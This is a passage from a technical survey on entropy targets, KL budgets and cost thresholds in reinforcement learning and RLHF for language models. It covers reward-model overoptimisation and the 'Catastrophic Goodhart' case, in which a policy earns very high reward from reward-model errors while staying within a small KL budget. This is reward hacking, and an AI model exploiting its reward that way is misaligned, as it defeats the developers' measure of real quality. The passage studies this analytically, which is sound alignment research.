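The formal problem averages entropy over the states that the current policy reaches. In practice, the algorithm draws its batches from a store of up to a million past steps, many of them collected by older policies. A policy can therefore meet the target on the stored states while its entropy in the states it now reaches is above or below the target.

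### Tuned and automatic temperatures

Haarnoja and colleagues tested the method by training simulated bodies to move, including a humanoid with 21 controls. They compared the automatic temperature with a fixed one tuned separately for each task, training each version five times from different random starting points. The automatic version worked well on every task, and they concluded that it largely removes the need to tune the temperature. Matching the tuned version is a success, since the automatic one had no tuning for individual tasks. But they published the results as learning curves without a table of final scores, and five runs are too few to detect small differences. They also used one rule for the target throughout, so we can learn little from the experiment about how much the target itself matters.

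They then trained a real four-legged robot, the Minitaur, which has eight motors. It learned to walk in about two hours, from 160,000 steps of experience spread over roughly 400 attempts. Although it trained only on flat ground, it could then walk up and down a slope, push through a pile of wooden blocks and go down stairs. Tuning by trial and error is hardest in settings like this, because every extra training run takes hours and too many falls damage the machine. The experiment shows that the automatic method is practical on a real robot, but it did not include a run with a fixed temperature, so a sensible guess at the temperature might have done as well. Only entropy had a target, and the reward still contained several ordinary penalties, including ones for pitching too far and for stretching the front legs under the body.

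### The default of minus one per dimension

The developer still has to choose H̄. Haarnoja and colleagues set it to minus the number of action dimensions, for example −6 for HalfCheetah, a simulated runner with six controls. They give no reason for this choice.

Entropy can be negative here because the actions are continuous. The policy gives each action a probability density, and −log of the density is negative when the density is greater than 1. If a policy chooses uniformly from an interval of width w, its entropy is log w. The actions run from −1 to 1, so a uniform choice over the whole range has an entropy of log 2, or 0.69 nats. An entropy of −1 corresponds to a width of e⁻¹, about 0.37, which is 18% of the range. For a bell curve, which is closer to what soft actor-critic uses, an entropy of −1 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.09.

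Scaling the target with the number of dimensions makes sense because the entropies of independent choices add up. However, the policy can divide that total among the dimensions in different ways. With two dimensions and a target of −2, it could spread its actions over a width of 0.37 in each dimension, or act completely randomly in one and stay within a width of 0.07 in the other.

The effect of an entropy target also depends on the units of the action. If the controls run from −10 to 10, an entropy of −1 still means a width of 0.37, but that is less than 2% of the range. The default therefore replaces dependence on the reward scale with dependence on the action scale. This is usually an improvement, since developers can standardise the range of the actions before training, while the size of the rewards shifts as the policy learns.

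*Soft Decomposed Policy-Critic* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) divides each dimension into slices, so that the policy chooses a slice instead of a point. The suitable target similarly depended on the number of slices, so the measure of entropy had to include that number. For example, a policy that spreads its choices over a width of 0.37 behaves the same with 20 slices as with 200, but it covers about 4 slices in the first case, which gives an entropy of 1.3 nats, and 37 in the second, which gives 3.6 nats.

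### Atari games and the meaning of a floor

When an agent chooses from a short list of joystick moves, entropy can't be negative and the default target has no meaning. An early proposal for such problems set the target at 98% of the maximum entropy. With nine actions, a policy at that level could pick its favourite only about 21% of the time, compared with 11% by pure chance. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2021) report in *Target Entropy Annealing for Discrete Soft Actor-Critic* that this target worked in some environments but did very badly in most, since few games have a good policy that is so random.

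If the target is very low, the policy's entropy may never reach it. In the game MsPacman, which has nine actions, Xu, Hu and their co-workers set the target at 1% of the maximum, or 0.022 nats. The policy's entropy fell to about 0.1 and stopped there, apparently because some of the moves have almost the same effect. Because entropy stayed above the target, the temperature kept shrinking exponentially towards zero. The entropy bonus then disappears, and the policy settles on the actions rated highest by a critic that has not yet learned much.

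Such behaviour is correct for a floor, because a constraint with slack needs no multiplier. It also shows how little a floor promises. Whenever entropy is above the target, the update lowers the temperature, and the reward usually pulls entropy down until it matches the target. Haarnoja and colleagues expected as much. When the policy can observe everything relevant, the policy that earns the most reward is deterministic, so they saw no need for an upper limit. In practice, then, the target works as a level to match, and a developer who sets a low floor in the hope of extra exploration early in training won't get it. (The algorithm they print doesn't stop the temperature at zero, although their derivation requires it. Below zero, the bonus would become a penalty on entropy and the floor a strict equality.)

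Xu, Hu and their co-workers therefore lowered the target during training. The target starts at the maximum entropy, the log of the number of actions. Each time the policy's entropy settles near the target, the algorithm multiplies the target by a fixed factor below 1. They compared this with constant targets of 98%, 50% and 1% of the maximum in 24 environments, mostly Atari games. The falling target did best in 8, more than any single constant did, and in the other 16 some constant did at least as well. But the best constant differs from game to game, and a developer can find it only by running them all.

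Lowering the target adds settings, such as how steady entropy must be before the next cut. In MsPacman, three values of this steadiness threshold gave similar scores. Lowering the target at fixed times instead worked much worse.

### Why entropy collapses in language models

The same difficulty arises when language models train on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics with known solutions. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm, the model writes several answers to each question and the program marks them right or wrong. Training then raises the probability of answers that score above the group's average and lowers the probability of the rest. An answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.

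Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting Entropy Regularization* that entropy under plain GRPO dropped sharply within the first 100 steps. Once a model writes nearly the same answer every time, every answer in the group gets the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Shen proves that, in a simple model where every token probability has its own parameter, the gradient of the expected reward is at most twice the policy's entropy, so it shrinks to zero as entropy does.

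*EntroPIC* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) explains the collapse by separating the effects of right and wrong answers. It proves, under simplifying assumptions, that training only on right answers lowers entropy and training only on wrong answers raises it. Reinforcing an answer the model already favours concentrates probability further, while pushing down a favoured answer spreads probability over the alternatives. According to *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), these effects don't cancel in GRPO, even though the advantages in each group average to zero, because models are consistently more confident in their right answers and confident answers change entropy more.

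Researchers disagree about whether a model must lose entropy to gain accuracy. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier finding that accuracy follows the curve b − a·exp(entropy), which implies that accuracy rises as entropy falls and reaches its maximum, b − a, when entropy is zero. Li and colleagues reply that the curve describes ordinary training. They argue that accuracy can rise while entropy stays level if an algorithm selects which answers the model learns from.

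Many recent training recipes leave out the obvious remedy, a fixed entropy bonus, because its weight is hard to tune. Zhang, Yuan and their co-workers trained a four-billion-parameter model on easy and hard mathematics problems. Raising the weight improved accuracy on the hard set but reduced it on the easy one. At a weight of 0.1, accuracy dropped suddenly on both, and the answers became much longer.

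Shen blames the size of the vocabulary. An entropy bonus pulls the policy towards choosing uniformly among all tokens. There may be more than 100,000 tokens, and nearly all are useless at any given point. In a small test with 100,000 actions, the bonus helped when 10 or 15 actions were optimal, but not when 5 or fewer were.

### Four kinds of target

These four groups all propose methods that measure entropy and correct it towards a stated level, but they state the level differently. The methods are AEnt (Shen), AER (Zhang and colleagues), EntroPIC (Yang and colleagues) and Entrocraft (Li and colleagues).

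| Method | Target for entropy | What the rule adjusts | How it lowers entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEnt | a band, such as 0.15 to 0.24 | the weight on an entropy bonus | by weakening the bonus |
| AER | 40% of the entropy at the start | the weight on an entropy bonus for hard questions | by weakening the bonus |
| EntroPIC | a constant, 0.1 in the main tests | how much right and wrong answers count | by counting right answers more |
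| Entrocraft | a band that falls during training | which answers the model learns from | by discarding wrong answers |

The levels are averages per token. A model would average 0.1 nats if one token in seven were an even choice between two options and the rest were certain. The numbers aren't comparable across methods, because AEnt excludes the least likely tokens when it measures entropy. Measured entropy also rises with the sampling temperature, a setting that makes a model's choices more random.

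A developer could also set the target for the total entropy over a whole answer. Xu, Hu and their co-workers write soft actor-critic's floor this way, as a discounted sum over all steps, although their loss still compares the target with an average per step. The difference matters for language models because the model's output determines the answer's length. A model could meet a floor of 100 nats per answer with 1,000 tokens at 0.1 nats each, or with 2,000 tokens at 0.05. Unlike a floor on the average per token, a floor on the total would let each token choice become less varied as long as answers grew longer.

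AEnt adjusts the weight on its entropy bonus only when entropy leaves a target band. The weight rises in proportion to the shortfall when entropy is below the band and falls in proportion to the excess when entropy is above it, within fixed limits. In one experiment, the weight started at 0.002 and had to stay between 0.0006 and 0.009, so the bonus never switched off completely. An entropy 0.05 nats below the band raised the weight by only 0.0001 per step.

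Shen tested the adaptive weight against a constant one, using the same measure of entropy for both. The two models scored about the same on mathematics. With the constant weight, entropy rose sharply midway through training and the answers filled with repeated reasoning, while the adaptive weight kept entropy and length steady. The target thus made training steadier and the answers shorter. AEnt also beat GRPO with a conventional bonus on most benchmarks, but the similar mathematics scores suggest that this gain in accuracy came mainly from ignoring unlikely tokens.

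Zhang, Yuan and their co-workers object to a fixed target because entropy at the start of training varies widely with the model, the data and the sampling temperature. A target of 0.2 might require a large fall in entropy in one run and none in another. AER measures entropy in the first training step and sets the target at a fraction τ of that value. At each step, the weight then rises by a fixed amount if entropy is below the target and falls by the same amount if it is above, but never goes below zero. DeepSeek's rule for balancing experts uses the same kind of step.

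AER also gives the bonus only to hard questions, which are those the model answers correctly less than 20% of the time. Each receives a share of the weight that grows as accuracy falls. With eight answers per question, a question the model never solves gets the full weight, a question it solves once gets 37.5%, and a question it solves twice or more gets nothing.

The tests on an eight-billion-parameter model allow a direct comparison of a target with a tuned weight. Averaging the accuracies that Zhang and colleagues report on four mathematics benchmarks gives:

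| Training method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 46.0% |
| GRPO with a tuned fixed weight | 48.8% |
| GRPO with the adaptive target only | 53.5% |
| GRPO with the hard-question rule only | 53.7% |
| Full AER | 55.4% |

The target beat the tuned weight by almost five points, the clearest evidence for using a target among these studies. But directing the bonus to hard questions helped just as much without a target. Clip-Cov, a rival method that has no target and limits the updates that reduce entropy most, reached 55.0%.

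AER still requires choosing τ, the fraction of the starting entropy to target. Accuracy was best at τ = 0.4, nearly as good at 0.5 and 0.6, and worse at 0.3 or below and above 0.8. The default of 0.4 also worked on a second dataset and an older model without retuning, which a fixed entropy target might not have done. But because τ is below 1, AER can only target less entropy than the model started with. If a model has already lost most of its variety before training begins, AER will hold it at a still lower level.

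**A constant.** EntroPIC, which comes from the Chinese company Tencent, has no entropy bonus at all. It multiplies the influence of right answers by 1 + α and that of wrong answers by 1 − α, where α here is a correction and not a temperature:

α = K_P·(entropy − target) + K_I·(sum of past values of entropy − target).

Yang and colleagues use K_P = 1 and K_I = 0.01. If entropy is 0.05 and the target is 0.1, the proportional part is −0.05, so right answers count 5% less and wrong answers 5% more, which pushes entropy up. If the shortfall lasts 100 steps, the accumulated part adds another −0.05, doubling the correction. The final version applies the correction only to tokens the model gives a probability above 95%, because changing their influence affects entropy the most while disturbing the rest of training the least.

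EntroPIC corrects entropy by changing how strongly the model learns from success and failure, which alters the main objective. An entropy bonus adds a separate term and leaves the rewards unchanged.

In the main experiment, Yang, Xu and their co-workers trained an eight-billion-parameter model on mathematics with an entropy target of 0.1. They trained it "on-policy", meaning the model learned from each batch of answers once, before its parameters changed. Across six benchmarks, EntroPIC averaged 58.7% accuracy, against 55.2% for GRPO and 56.9% for AEC, an earlier method that keeps entropy from falling below a floor. With several attempts per problem, EntroPIC got at least one right answer on 77.0% of problems, against 73.2% for GRPO. The GRPO runs had no entropy bonus, so the 3.5-point gain in accuracy shows the value of controlling entropy, but not whether a target beats a well-chosen weight.

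They also tested "off-policy" training, which splits each batch into four updates, so that the later updates use answers from a slightly outdated model. This mismatch gives entropy a steady push of its own. A purely proportional correction then behaves like the proportional heater and settles away from the target, while the accumulated term removes the error. The scores followed the same order:

| Off-policy method | Average accuracy | At least one right answer |
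|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 49.3% | 69.4% |
| EntroPIC, proportional only | 52.2% | 72.2% |
| EntroPIC, proportional and integral | 54.7% | 73.2% |

The paper's proof that the proportional term alone is enough for on-policy training assumes that entropy would stay at the target without correction. But entropy fell sharply after 1,000 steps in the paper's own GRPO run, which contradicts this assumption. With a steady downward pull on entropy, a purely proportional rule would settle below the target in on-policy training too. The main results don't depend on the proportional term being enough, because those experiments used both terms.

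When they tried other targets, accuracy fell slightly as the target rose, while the chance of at least one right answer increased:

| Target | Average accuracy | At least one right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 57.4% | 72.5% |
| 0.2 | 56.3% | 74.9% |
| 0.3 | 56.0% | 75.5% |

A developer might therefore prefer a low target for showing users a single answer and a high one for generating many answers and checking them. The differences in results between targets are small compared with the variation between reports, though. With the same target of 0.1, the main experiment gave 58.7% and 77.0%, partly because it used the best checkpoint. Searching for the target also takes a lot of compute, as one run of 2,000 steps uses about 20,000 GPU-hours.

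Yang and colleagues admit that developers have to set the target by hand and tune it carefully for each model and task. They used a target of 0.3 when they raised the sampling temperature and 0.4 for a smaller model that writes out long chains of reasoning. The need for tuning supports the case for tying the target to the starting entropy.

Entrocraft controls entropy by discarding answers from training only when entropy leaves a target band. It discards answers with a positive advantage when entropy is below the band, and those with a negative advantage when entropy is above it. Entropy responds within a few steps, so the developer can draw a curve in advance and have training follow it. Although the curve changes on a preset schedule, it is still a target because the corrections depend on measured entropy.

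Li and colleagues used this to compare a constant target of 0.5 with bands that fell from 0.6–0.7 to 0.1–0.2, either linearly or along a cosine curve. With the constant target, training became unstable and performance dropped after about 200,000 samples. With both falling bands, performance was still improving after 400,000 samples, and the linear band was slightly ahead. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to wrong answers becoming scarce as the model improves. Raising entropy requires learning from wrong answers alone, so late in training each correction uses very few examples.

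That reasoning applies more to high targets than to constant ones. Yang, Xu and their co-workers held entropy at 0.1 over roughly a million questions without such trouble. The reasoning also applies most strongly to Entrocraft, which discards every right answer when entropy is too low, whereas EntroPIC only reduces their influence. Lowering the target at fixed times failed with soft actor-critic in MsPacman, so the best way to lower a target probably depends on how the algorithm controls entropy.

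On three mathematics benchmarks, GRPO averaged 53.5% with Entrocraft, 47.0% with a conventional entropy bonus, and 47.2% alone. EntroPIC scored 46.6%, slightly below plain GRPO, although it produced at least one right answer a little more often. Li and colleagues ran EntroPIC themselves, on different data and a model half the size of the original, so its target may not have suited the new conditions.

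## KL budgets in training from human feedback

Developers have limited KL divergence in RLHF both with fixed weights and with targets, which are usually called KL budgets.

### Step size and total drift

Papers on RLHF use KL to measure two distances. The distance from the previous policy is the size of the latest step, which PPO's clipping and its early KL penalty are meant to limit. KL budgets in RLHF apply to the other distance, the total drift from the reference model, because the reward model learned from answers like the reference model's and may misjudge answers that are different.

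Small steps can still add up to a large drift. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that without a KL penalty, the divergence from the starting model grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. If one update moves the policy by 0.001 nats, 100 updates in the same direction move it by about 10 nats, rather than the 0.1 that simple addition would give. Limiting the step size slows the drift, and Gao and colleagues note that a well-tuned PPO drifts much more slowly for this reason.

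### The best policy for a given weight

Without a separate safety requirement, Huang and colleagues' formula for the best policy under a KL weight of β becomes

π(answer) = π_ref(answer) · exp(reward/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Raising an answer's reward by β multiplies its odds by e, about 2.7.

Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give either of two answers, with rewards of 1 and 0. If β is 1, the better answer gets a probability of 73% and the divergence is 0.11 nats. Doubling the rewards then has very different effects under a weight and a budget:

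| | Rewards 1 and 0 | Rewards 2 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight of 1: probability of the better answer | 73% | 88% |
| Fixed weight of 1: KL in nats | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Budget of 0.11 nats: probability of the better answer | 73% | 73% |
| Budget of 0.11 nats: weight required | 1 | 2 |

Under the fixed weight, KL triples. Under the budget, the weight doubles and the policy stays the same.

### Why the same weight gave different distances

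A developer can avoid most of this trouble by rescaling the rewards. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) did this in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early application of RLHF to language models at OpenAI. They trained GPT-2 to continue book passages in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and to summarise articles. They scaled each reward model so that its scores for the reference model's answers had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Even so, runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL values, which made the resulting models hard to compare. The researchers introduced a KL target to fix this.

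For a given reward model and β, only one policy is best, so all runs that reached it would have the same KL. Ziegler and colleagues' runs generally stopped short of it. In a test with a known reward, their policies' reward was still well below the best achievable after two million samples, although longer training closed most of the gap. The final KL therefore depends on the length and course of training as well as on the weight. A controller that measures KL can correct for these influences without identifying them.

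Their controller works as follows:

e = (KL − target)/target, cut off at −0.2 and 0.2

β ← β · (1 + 0.1·e)

Suppose the target is 8 nats and the measured KL is 12. The relative error is 0.5, which the cut-off reduces to 0.2, so β rises by 2%. If KL stays that high, β doubles in about 35 steps. Without the cut-off, it would rise by 5% a step and double in about 14 steps. Corrections are smaller near the target. At 8.4 nats, β rises by 0.5% a step.

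Ziegler and colleagues call this a proportional controller in log space. In the thermostat example, it corresponds to integral correction, because each step adds to the logarithm of β. The rule multiplies β, so the weight stays positive.

The rule can weaken the penalty too much at the start of training. The policy begins as a copy of the reference model, so KL starts at zero and β falls by 2% a step. If KL takes 100 steps to reach 80% of the target, β will have fallen to 13% of its starting value. The policy may then overshoot the target, and β needs about another 100 steps at the maximum rate to return to its starting value. The style-task runs in Ziegler et al. were long enough for this, at about 2,000 batches each, but a run of a few hundred batches might not be.

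### Reading a budget in nats

The budgets were 6 nats for descriptive text and 10 nats for cheerful text. These can be compared with best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers and a reward model picks the highest-scoring one. The KL of this procedure is log n − (n − 1)/n, so 6 nats corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,100 answers, and 10 nats to the best of about 60,000.

In these style tasks, the people comparing the texts judged only style, and Ziegler and colleagues relied on the KL term to keep the text coherent and on topic. A larger KL brought more reward but less natural writing, so a developer could read samples at several KL values and decide how much drift was acceptable.

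Like a target for total entropy, a KL budget for whole answers allows less per token as answers get longer. Ziegler and colleagues' continuations were all 24 tokens long, so a budget of 10 nats allowed 0.42 nats per token. For an answer of 1,000 tokens, the same budget would allow only 0.01 nats per token.

Most budgets apply to the average over prompts. Like soft actor-critic's average entropy floor, this lets the policy use the allowance where it increases reward most. But an average can hide large changes in the model's behavior on a few prompts.

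### InstructGPT's fixed weight

OpenAI later used a fixed KL weight instead of a target. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, a set of GPT-3 models trained with RLHF to follow users' requests. The KL weight was 0.02 for models ranging from 1.3 billion to 175 billion parameters.

The effect of that weight depends on the reward scale. In InstructGPT's reward model, the difference between two answers' scores is the log odds that a person would prefer the higher-scoring one, so an answer that people prefer 73% of the time scores one point more. With a weight of 0.02, the best policy multiplies an answer's odds by e⁵⁰ for each extra point. In the two-answer example, it would practically always give the better answer. How far the models drifted therefore probably also depended on the learning rate and the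 length of training, which was 256,000 episodes in batches of 512.

In the first experiments, the penalty also didn't stop RLHF from making the models worse at public benchmarks such as reading comprehension. Ouyang and colleagues reduced the damage by mixing in ordinary training on predicting text, with its own fixed weight of 27.8. KL divergence measures changes in the model's output probabilities, so it only indirectly measures the abilities a developer wants to keep. A developer worried about a particular benchmark could instead set a target score for it.

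### When reward fell under adaptive control

Zhu, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment*, report a case in which Ziegler and colleagues' controller seems to have done harm. Zhu and colleagues trained a model with 125 million parameters on conversations that people had rated for helpfulness and harmlessness. With PPO and no KL limit, the reward rose to a high level and KL became very large. With the controller and a starting weight of 0.05, the reward began to fall midway through the run. They explain that the model had moved so far from the reference that the KL term outweighed the reward. The model could then improve its combined score by giving up reward and moving back toward the reference.

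A budget should cause some loss of reward after an overshoot, since part of the reward came from drift that the developer had ruled out. The problem is the overshoot itself. The falling penalty weight at the start of training could have caused it, but Zhu and colleagues did not test this.

The experiment is also weak evidence against targets. It used one small model and one random seed, and it compared the controller with training that had no KL limit, so a fixed weight might have done no better. Zhu and colleagues also saw instability when they trained without the controller. PPO was steadier with larger models, and at six billion parameters it controlled KL slightly better than their own method.

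That method, called APA, uses a fixed weight. It trains the policy directly towards the exponential formula above by reducing the squared difference between the policy's log-probabilities and the formula's. In a direct comparison, a larger weight kept KL lower, but the weight still needed tuning. Zhu and colleagues used 0.1 for most of the experiments and raised it to 1 to stabilise the training of Dolly, a seven-billion-parameter model.

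### True reward along the curve

Controlling KL is useful only if it leads to better models. Gao and colleagues studied this with a reward model of 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, because collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much. They treated this model's scores as the truth and used them to label pairs of answers. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the labels, and trained policies against these smaller models.

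As KL grew, the true score rose, reached a peak and then fell, while the smaller reward model's score kept rising. Gao and colleagues call this overoptimisation. If d is the square root of the KL from the starting model, the true score under reinforcement learning follows

true score = d · (a − b·log d),

where a and b are constants that they fitted to the results. The peak comes where log d = a/b − 1. For illustration, if a is 1 and b is 0.5, the true score peaks at 7.4 nats, and by 55 nats the whole improvement is gone. A controller set to 55 nats would work perfectly and deliver a model no better than the original.

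Larger reward models had a smaller b, so they supported larger budgets. The size of the policy made little difference. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peaks at almost the same KL. A developer might therefore be able to find a good budget with a small policy and reuse it for a larger one with the same reward model. However, Gao and colleagues tested only these two sizes.

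Their results on the KL penalty itself are less encouraging. A stronger penalty made the policy settle earlier, but the true score at any given KL was the same as without a penalty, so the penalty was equivalent to stopping training early.

At a given KL, a penalty produced a higher score than stopping early on the reward that the policy trained on, as expected. The true score did not improve, so the additional reward came from the reward model's mistakes. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to training settings, and they tested it with only one size of policy and reward model. If the result holds more widely, a budget's benefit is letting the developer choose a point on the curve, and saving copies of the model during an unpenalised run and keeping the one at the desired KL would work equally well.

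A KL budget also places only a loose limit on behaviour. Gao and colleagues point out that some changes increase KL without affecting the reward, while a small, well-targeted change can alter behaviour substantially and add little KL. For example, if the reference model gives a certain kind of answer once in a million times, raising that rate to one in ten adds only 1.06 nats of KL, provided the relative probabilities of all other answers stay the same.

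### Direct preference methods

Many developers train on preferences without a separate reward model. The best-known method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), solves the exponential formula for the reward. If a policy is the best one for some reward, that reward equals β·log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. DPO adjusts the policy until this implied reward ranks the preferred answers above the rejected ones.

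In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on summarising Reddit posts. They used models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven values of β, and had GPT-4 compare the results with summaries written by people. The models' win rate rose and then fell as KL increased. Gao and colleagues' formula fitted this curve well, even though these methods use no separate reward model. Runs with a small β performed best after only a quarter of the training data, then got worse while KL kept rising.

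The seven values of β that Rafailov and colleagues describe as different KL budgets are penalty weights, so they don't directly set how far a model drifts. At the same β, the smallest model drifted much further than the larger ones, and models trained with IPO generally drifted less than those trained with the other two methods. A developer who wanted a KL of 5 nats would need a different β for each size and method, and would also have to decide when to stop training.

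Enforcing a real budget would take extra work with these methods. They learn from a fixed collection of answer pairs, so the policy never generates answers during training. To measure its KL from the reference model, a developer would have to pause training regularly and sample answers from the policy.

### The largest gain for a budget

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, work out the most reward that any policy can gain for a given KL. When a policy is the best one for a weight β, its average reward exceeds the reference model's by exactly

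β · [KL(π, π_ref) + KL(π_ref, π)].

The second term is the divergence in the opposite direction, averaged over the reference model's choices. In the two-answer example with β = 1, the average reward rises from 0.50 to 0.73. The two divergences are 0.11 and 0.12 nats, which add up to the gain of 0.23.

The gain also equals the covariance, across the reference model's answers, between the reward and exp(reward/β)/Z. The KL of the best policy is its average reward divided by β, minus log Z. A developer can estimate these quantities before any training by sampling answers from the reference model and scoring them. Repeating the calculation for many values of β gives the curve of reward against KL and shows which β matches a chosen budget. Fewer than 1,000 answers per prompt were typically enough. Larger budgets need more, because a few rare, high-scoring answers then dominate the averages.

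This resembles Huang and colleagues' method of turning a safety target into a fixed weight, but it has the problem that Ziegler and colleagues met. The KL is calculated for the best policy, which training may not reach. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared the theoretical limit with best-of-n sampling, PPO and GRPO on two tasks, summarising and avoiding harmful answers. Best-of-n sampling came close to the limit at every KL, but PPO and GRPO gained only a fraction of the possible reward, even after an extensive search for good settings.

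Monteiro Paes and colleagues see this as a structural limitation of current reinforcement-learning methods. Ziegler and colleagues found that longer training closed most of a similar gap, which suggests that some of the shortfall may come from stopping too soon. In either case, a developer can't rely on the calculated weight to produce the intended KL, so a controller that measures KL is still useful. Best-of-n avoids the problem but takes a lot of compute to run, since the model has to generate n answers for each one it delivers.

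The limit applies to the reward used in training. A smaller β amplifies any errors in that reward. When the reward model overrates an answer by one point, the best policy multiplies that answer's odds by an extra factor of 2.7 if β is 1 and 22,000 if β is 0.1.

### How the budget should grow with the data

A reward model trained on more comparisons should be reliable over a wider range of answers, and so support a larger budget. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, estimate how much larger. They assume that the true rewards of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and prove that the gain over the reference model is at most

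σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

K is the KL budget, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. While K is smaller than the logarithm, the limit grows with the square root of K. Monteiro Paes and colleagues' formula gives the same result, σ·√(2K), when rewards follow a bell curve. Once K exceeds the logarithm, more drift cannot help, because the comparisons don't contain enough information to identify better answers.

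The budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, by about 2.3 nats for each tenfold increase. The returns diminish quickly. If p is 1, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the limit on the gain by less than 40%.

Aouad and colleagues tested this over the same range, using a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of human judges. For the smallest reward model they trained, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best achievable gain. Log M itself explained 99.0%, so that experiment could not distinguish the two. With accurate labels, the square root was the better fit for the two larger reward models.

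The experiments covered best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of sampled answers, but not reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL for the same improvement. For this reason, and because p is unknown, the formula can't supply a budget for an RLHF run. It might still help a developer who has found a good budget by experiment and then collects more data.

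### When no KL budget is safe

All of these curves assume that very large errors in the reward are extremely rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines what happens when they are not. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that large values become rare only slowly, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward despite the KL penalty while being no more useful than the reference model. When large errors become rare very quickly (light-tailed errors), relaxing the penalty lets the best policies become arbitrarily useful.

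Suppose an answer from the reference model scores above R with probability exp(−√R), which is a heavy tail. A new policy copies the reference model almost all the time, but with a small probability p it gives an answer that scores about R. Its KL divergence from the reference model is less than p·√R nats, and its average reward is higher by about p·R.

| Score of the rare answer | Probability under the new policy | Added reward | KL in nats | Rényi divergence of order 2 |
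|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1 | under 0.1 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 10 | under 0.1 | 86 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 100 | under 0.1 | 982 |

All three policies fit within a budget of 0.1 nats. If the high scores are errors, the answers are no better than before, and even a perfect controller would not detect the problem. A fixed weight fails too, because the penalty stays below 0.1·β while the added reward keeps growing. Replacing the weight with a target doesn't solve this, because the problem is using KL to measure drift.

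The last column shows Rényi divergence of order 2, which *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes as an alternative to KL. KL is the average of the logarithm of the ratio between each answer's new and old probabilities. Rényi divergence of order 2 takes the logarithm after averaging the ratios, so one answer that has become vastly more likely can dominate the result. The paper proves that a fixed Rényi budget puts a finite limit on the reward gain for a broad class of heavy tails, including the one in this example.

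Developers may not need protection against heavy-tailed reward error yet. Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed error, although they expect that future sources of reward could be different. Zhang and colleagues deliberately created heavy tails by raising rewards to powers as high as 10 and searching for text that the reward model scored too highly. In those tests, Rényi penalties kept the training reward in closer agreement with a separate, stronger reward model than KL penalties did. Developers could also remove the tail directly by capping the reward model's scores.

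### Answers that a program can check

The case for a KL budget is weaker when a program marks the answers, as in the mathematics training that uses entropy targets. Ziegler and colleagues used a KL term because it acted as an entropy bonus, kept the policy where the reward model was accurate, and kept the text coherent. A program that compares an answer with a known solution doesn't become less accurate as the policy drifts, and a developer can control entropy separately. The remaining reason for a KL budget is to protect qualities that the program doesn't check, such as readable writing or skill at other tasks. InstructGPT's losses on public benchmarks suggest that a KL penalty may not protect these qualities well enough by itself.

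## Cost thresholds for harmful outputs

A KL budget limits harm only indirectly. In the earlier example, a model could start giving a once-in-a-million answer one time in ten while using only about one nat of the budget. Developers can instead score every answer for harm and set a target for that score.

### Constrained decision processes

Researchers in reinforcement learning call this kind of problem a constrained decision process. An ordinary decision process has situations, actions, the chances of moving from one situation to another after each action, and a reward for each step. The constrained version adds a cost for each step and a threshold d on the expected total cost. (There can be several costs, each with its own threshold.) The task is to find the best policy among those that respect the threshold:

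maximise E[reward] subject to E[cost] ≤ d.

*Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (Latham and Moharrami, 2026) traces such problems back to 1970. It treats the chatbot version as a single-stage problem in which the prompt is the situation and the complete answer is the action. The expected cost is then an average over the prompts and the answers the model might give to each.

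### Giving harm a zero point

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) applied this framework to language models. Paid workers first marked each answer as safe or unsafe after checking it against 14 categories of harm, such as hate speech, privacy violations and self-harm. An answer counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any category. The workers then ranked answers to the same prompt separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, so they didn't have to decide which mattered more. If the prompt asked how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer would rank higher for helpfulness and a refusal would rank higher for harmlessness. The workers agreed with one another 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

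The helpfulness rankings train a reward model in the usual way, and the harmlessness rankings help train a cost model. Rankings alone can't support an absolute threshold, because they reveal only the differences between scores and don't fix where zero is. Costs of 1 and 3 predict the same preference as costs of −3 and −1, but only the second pair is below zero. Latham and Moharrami point out that adding the same number to all the scores for a prompt leaves every predicted preference unchanged.

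In Safe RLHF, the safe and unsafe labels fix it. For each pair of answers, the cost model's training loss is

−log σ(C₁ − C₂) − log σ(s₁·C₁) − log σ(s₂·C₂).

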